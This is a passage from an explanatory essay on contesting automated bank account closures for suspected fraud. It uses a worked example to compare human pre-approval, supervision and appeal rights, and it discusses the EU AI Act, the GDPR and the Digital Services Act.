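Replacing a machine with a person does not end domination if the person answers only to the same company. If an employee must approve each closure and spends 20 minutes on it, the bank needs about 333 hours of work a month, or roughly two full-time staff. Suppose the staff spare 60 of the honest customers and mistakenly spare 45 fraudsters. The translator may be among the 60, but the employee sees only the bank's file and works for the bank. If the employee approves the closure and there is no appeal, the translator depends on the bank's will as much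 as before.

With a power to intervene, by contrast, the system closes accounts at once, and a supervisor can stop it. The supervisor might notice if a faulty update tripled closures overnight. But a single wrong closure among 1,000 would look like all the others, and the translator has no way to get the supervisor to act.

With a right of appeal, the system also closes accounts at once, but each customer can ask for a hearing. Suppose 80 of the honest customers and 50 of the fraudsters appeal, and each hearing takes an hour. The hearings take 130 hours in total, much less than approving every closure. They may also be more accurate, because the translator can supply invoices that were not in the bank's file. If 72 of the honest customers win, 28 lose their accounts wrongly, compared with 40 when employees approve closures in advance. But all 100 honest customers go without their money for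 some days, and 20 of the 28 never appealed, perhaps because they were ill or did not know that they could.

The bank could reduce the harm by letting the system freeze an account but not close it. Rent and other essential payments would continue while the customer had time to respond, and a person would decide any contested closure. That person needs the evidence and the power to overrule the fraud team, or the hearing would be nominal. Telling customers exactly what triggered the freeze would help fraudsters avoid it next time, so an independent ombudsman might have to see details that the customer cannot. To challenge the decision, the translator could also use an AI system as an informing check that goes through the evidence and prepares a reply.

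European law would give the translator only part of this. Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not apply even after 2027, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply, because ending a contract is a legal effect. If the bank relies on the contract exception, the translator can demand human intervention and contest the closure. If it relies on a law that authorises automated fraud controls, the translator gets whatever safeguards that law provides.

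The EU's Digital Services Act requires a large social network that suspends an account to give reasons and to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. The company may not decide those complaints by automated means alone, and the user can take the dispute to an outside body or a court. The Act allows an automated system to suspend the account before a person reviews the case, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be better than the system at spotting abuse.

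An AI system could reasonably handle the first stage of such an appeal, perhaps faster and more accurately than the bank's staff. The translator would still need to be able to appeal further to an ombudsman or court that can reopen the account and order the bank to change its rules. If the only further appeal were to another AI system that no one could overrule, the translator might well win, but would depend on that system remaining fair.
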